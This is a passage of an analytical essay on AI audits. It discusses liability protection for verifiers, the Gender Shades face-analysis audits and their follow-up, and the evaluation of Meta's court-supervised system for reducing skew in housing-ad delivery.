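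One argument for this protection is that the claims could be very large. The bill defines a catastrophic incident as one that causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. No small non-profit could pay claims of that size, and a large accounting firm might decide that an audit fee wasn't worth risking its whole business. Fear of lawsuits may also make auditors less useful, since they can fill their reports with disclaimers or decline to reach a conclusion, as EY and KPMG did on the platform duties that the European Commission was investigating. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and usually has far more money.

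Liability may also deter small auditors less than people expect. Suppose an auditor with $5 million in assets skips some tests, and this raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 1,000, for an expected damage of $1 million. The auditor can't lose more than the $5 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, which is probably much less than it saves by skipping the tests.

However, people trust financial auditors partly because bad work can ruin them. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. A verifier with legal protection could still lose its reputation and licence, but only if someone discovered its bad work, and lawsuits are one of the main ways that happens. The bill would make bad work harder to uncover because victims couldn't demand the verifier's internal documents until a judge had ruled on any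 request to dismiss the case. Those documents are often the only evidence of what the verifier knew.

The protection also fits badly with the rest of the bill. A verifier whose client chooses and pays it already has a reason to be lenient, and the protection removes most of the risk of being sued, which is one of the few reasons to be strict.

A better balance would be to make verifiers liable for careless work up to a fixed limit and require them to carry insurance for that amount. With a limit of $100 million, the expected cost of the skipped tests in the example would rise from $5,000 to $100,000. An insurer would have to cover that cost, so it would have good reason to examine how the verifier worked before setting the price. This depends on insurers being willing to sell such policies, which is uncertain because they have little experience of AI disasters. Complete protection for honest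 mistakes might be necessary for the first few years, but there seems to be little reason to extend it to lies that cause only financial loss.

The audited firms might want protection too, since fear of lawsuits may be one reason some New York employers didn't post their audits. A law could encourage openness by stopping plaintiffs from using the audit report itself in court, while still letting them prove the same facts in other ways. Opponents could fairly reply that rejected job applicants often have no other way to get those facts.

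Protecting a firm from lawsuits because it passed an audit is much harder to defend. A pass would be worth a lot of money, which would give the firm an even stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. If the auditor were also protected, the victims of a disaster that both failed to prevent might have nobody to sue.

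## What changes after an audit

Laws that require audits are based on the assumption that audits improve the systems and benefit the people those systems affect. Several outcomes can count as success, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Outcome | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|
| The auditor finds a fault | The auditor's findings against faults that someone else planted or already knew about |
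| The auditor or firm discloses it | What the auditor found against what the published report contains |
| The measured result improves | The same test before and after the audit, at audited firms and at similar firms that nobody audited |
| Fewer people come to harm | What happens to the people affected, such as who gets a job or a home, at both kinds of firm |

Estimating an audit's effect requires a comparison with similar unaudited firms, because software often improves without an audit. Suppose an audited firm's error rate falls from 20% to 8%, while the rate at unaudited firms falls from 20% to 12%. The audit then seems to account for 4 of the 12 percentage points. If the unaudited firms improved because they feared being audited next, the audit accounts for more.

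Harm is harder to measure than a test score. Diakopoulos notes that some effects of AI become visible only after a long time, and by then many other things besides the audit have usually happened.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that an audit improved commercial AI comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photo. Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker".

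All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. The rates were 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men, 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The pattern was much the same among members of the South African parliament alone, whose portraits were of consistent quality. This comparison helps rule out differences in photo quality between countries, which could have explained the gap because nearly all the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments.

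On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The public version named them and received wide press coverage from 9 February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
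|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their products by the second. Each product's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not make the products worse for other users.

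### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the study influenced them. It is harder to say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

Equal technical progress across the industry is unlikely to explain the improvement at the three named companies. Their average error rate on darker-skinned women fell 22.5 points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. Nobody ran the test on Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so their improvement is unknown, but they averaged 26.9% in 2018. To have improved by as many points, they would have needed an average error rate of about 49% in 2017, which is roughly what random guessing would produce.

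Unequal progress among the companies is more plausible. IBM's error rate after the audit was still 17.0%, closer to Kairos's 22.5% than to Microsoft's 1.5%. The companies therefore differed for reasons other than whether the study had named them. Kairos was also a poor comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Amazon released an update in November 2018, two months before the follow-up study named it.

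A company could have improved its results on the audit's photos more than on other people's faces. The researchers had not shared their set of photos with any company, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites, and the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new version on a replica. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the products on a separate set of photos with a similar balance of people. Official portraits are also easier for the products than most photos, because people face the camera in good light.

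The three named companies had the three lowest error rates in 2018. If naming made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five. With only five companies, no ranking could have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The timing also suggests that publicity was not the only cause. IBM released its new version 66 days after the companies received the paper, only two weeks after the press coverage began. IBM had probably started work before the coverage, in response to the private warning or because it expected publicity. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days to release theirs.

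I think the audit probably sped up the fixes at IBM and Microsoft. There is less evidence about Megvii, partly because the researchers looked only at statements in English.

These error rates don't measure harm, and nobody counted how many people the old versions had misclassified in real use or what happened to them as a result. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to remedy the errors by making its training data more diverse. It assembled a set of face photos from the image-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

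### Limits on police sales

In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its face comparison software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to police until Congress had regulated it. Campaigners often credit the audits for these decisions. They had cited *Gender Shades* as evidence in letters to Amazon and to Axon, a police equipment company. Kamala Harris, then a senator, also cited it in letters to three federal agencies.

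But *Gender Shades* had been public for 28 months by then, and all three announcements came within weeks of the start of nationwide protests over racism and policing. San Francisco, Oakland and other cities had also begun to ban or restrict government use of face recognition. The protests explain the timing better than the audits do, though the audits may be why face recognition was one of the things companies chose to give up.

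Whether these decisions reduced harm depends on what the police did next. A department that lost access to Amazon's software could buy a competitor's, which might be more accurate or less.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's case is more informative about legal pressure because the company first made voluntary promises and later had to meet numerical targets under court supervision. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. The company quickly promised to build a system to catch such ads.

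Facebook's algorithm shows an ad to the people it predicts are likely to respond, so the ad can reach mostly white users or mostly men even if the advertiser chose a balanced audience. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues isolated this effect by running pairs of ads with the same target audience. Any difference in who saw the two ads therefore had to come from the platform. Facebook settled a lawsuit with the National Fair Housing Alliance that year, but a later outside audit found that the tools it had changed were still biased.

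The federal housing department investigated and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in June 2022. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, puts the penalty at $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. That amount is trivial for Meta, and the important part of the settlement required the company to change how it delivers housing ads.

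### The Variance Reduction System

Meta decides which ad to show by holding an instant auction, in which each ad's value is

advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality score

Meta's new Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bid while an ad is running. If too few women are seeing a housing ad, for example, the system can bid more for users who resemble those the ad has missed. It does not receive any individual's race or sex.

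The settlement measures each ad's *variance*, the difference between the people who saw the ad and those who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of ad's impressions|

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Each group's share of the eligible audience depends on how many ads of any kind its members saw in the past 30 days. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is then ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

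In January 2023, the Justice Department (2023) told the court that it and Meta had agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within 5% and 10% variance. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, would check whether Meta met them. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice.

The table shows the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

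| Measure | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had only applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. It did not have the individual records and did not run ads of its own, so it could not confirm that the totals were right.

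Besides checking the arithmetic, Guidehouse created artificial data to test Meta's methods for sampling users and adding statistical noise to protect their privacy. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, but accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as standard practice. It also found that Meta had left some impressions out of the calculation, but concluded that this did not affect compliance.

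The settlement seems to have allowed a more thorough check. The Justice Department announced that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would resolve disputes about what Meta had to provide.

### What the agreed measure missed

In 2025, researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California published the first fully independent evaluation of the system. One of them, Aleksandra Korolova, had also worked on the 2019 study that found skewed delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad.

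- **Counting impressions instead of people.** If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance is zero.
- **Counting all ads equally.** An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed 10% variance, and Meta could choose the largest. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions.
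- **Levelling down.** Meta could reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to anyone else.

The agreement has these loopholes, but that doesn't show that Meta used them. It would be easy to check whether Meta used the second, because Guidehouse already received each ad's impression count and could have reported whether the ads over the limit were mostly large ones.

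In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn based on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system does not account for other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin. It also does not account for groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women.

### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues also tested the system with real ads, using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The audiences were random samples of North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex.

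The researchers ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed little correction because it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the system.

For race, the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads run with the system on. The test therefore partly compared those ads with their own average. It is good evidence that the system made delivery more consistent across very different ads, but not that delivery matched the true eligible audience.

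With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad. Black users' or women's share of the audience could therefore become more proportionate even as fewer people in each group saw the ad.

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally between four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of 36 further comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. So there was another way to reduce the skew, and it was probably better than Meta's.

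*Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that Meta's system works only on Meta's platforms and discusses splitting the ad budget as an alternative. But equal spending doesn't guarantee equal delivery, and advertisers often don't know the race of their audience. The settlement also bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by race or sex, so Meta, not the advertiser, would have to divide the budget.

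These tests measured who saw an ad. Nobody seems to have measured whether the change helped more Black families find a home. That would be much harder, because a researcher would need to know who saw the ads, who applied and who got the home, with and without the system.

### What legal force added

After the settlement, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which makes it possible to compare a legal duty with a promise. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with each label on three different audiences:

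| Label | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Housing (targets required by the settlement) | 43–44% |
| Jobs or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |

If 42% of the eligible audience was Black, as estimated, the ads labelled as housing were well within the 10% limit and those labelled as jobs or credit were outside it. The ad was the same under each label, so the comparison between labels doesn't depend on that estimate.

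This is the most direct evidence here that legal force matters, but it comes from one unusual ad and three audiences. The result may also have another explanation, such as Meta having introduced the system for housing ads first and had more time to adjust it. Repeating the test with real job ads would give stronger evidence.

Meta changed how it delivered housing ads only after the government sued, although outside researchers and journalists had documented problems for years. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility. That goes too far, since the new system reduced the bias without eliminating it and made ads more expensive. But Meta could evidently have done more before the lawsuit than it did.

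The audits gave the government more reason to suspect Meta's delivery algorithm, but the researchers could not have made Meta change it without the government's lawsuit.

The court's oversight ended on 27 June 2026. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of what Meta has done with the system since then. Anyone with an advertising account could repeat the 2025 tests to see whether the skew in housing ads has returned. If it has, that would be stronger evidence for the value of legal force than any available now.

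### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the studies by how well their designs separate the effect of an audit from everything else happening at the time, with the strongest first.

| Design | Example | What it found | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Environmental audits in Gujarat | Auditors reported more truthfully under new rules, and plants polluted less | Compared two ways of auditing, not audits with no audits; not about AI |
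| Randomised | Paired ads on Facebook | Meta's system made delivery more even but reached fewer people | Tested the remedy, not whether audits led Meta to adopt it |
| Before and after, with a comparison | *Gender Shades* and its follow-up | Error rates fell sharply at the companies named first | No earlier results for the two comparison companies |
| Before and after alone | EU platform audits, 2024 and 2025 | The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% | Different services in each year, and no unaudited platforms |
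| Counts and compliance figures | New York hiring audits; Guidehouse's reviews of Meta | 18 of 391 employers had posted audit reports; Meta met its targets | No earlier figures to compare with |

A well-designed study is most useful if it also measures the right outcome. The Gujarat experiment comes closest to measuring harm, because it measured pollution, which can make people ill. The AI studies mostly measure only test results or who saw an ad.

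*Gender Shades* and the Meta case are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers have more reason to follow up an audit that attracted attention, and attention also helps make companies respond. If three of 20 audits led to fixes, and researchers followed up only the five most famous, they might find all three and conclude that 60% of audits work, when the true figure was 15%.

Researchers could avoid this problem by tracking every audit of a certain kind. For example, the EU's platform rules require audits only of services above a certain size, so researchers could compare services just above that threshold with services just below it, although there may be too few of either for a clear result.

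An auditor could also run an experiment to measure what publicity adds to a private warning, which the *Gender Shades* studies could not do. It would test 40 hiring tools, tell each vendor its result privately, and then publicly name 20 of the tools at random. Six months later, it would retest all 40, compare the two groups, and name the rest. With 20 vendors in each group, only a large effect would stand out. Employers would also keep using the 20 unnamed tools during those months without knowing about their faults, so the auditor should immediately name any tool with a serious one.
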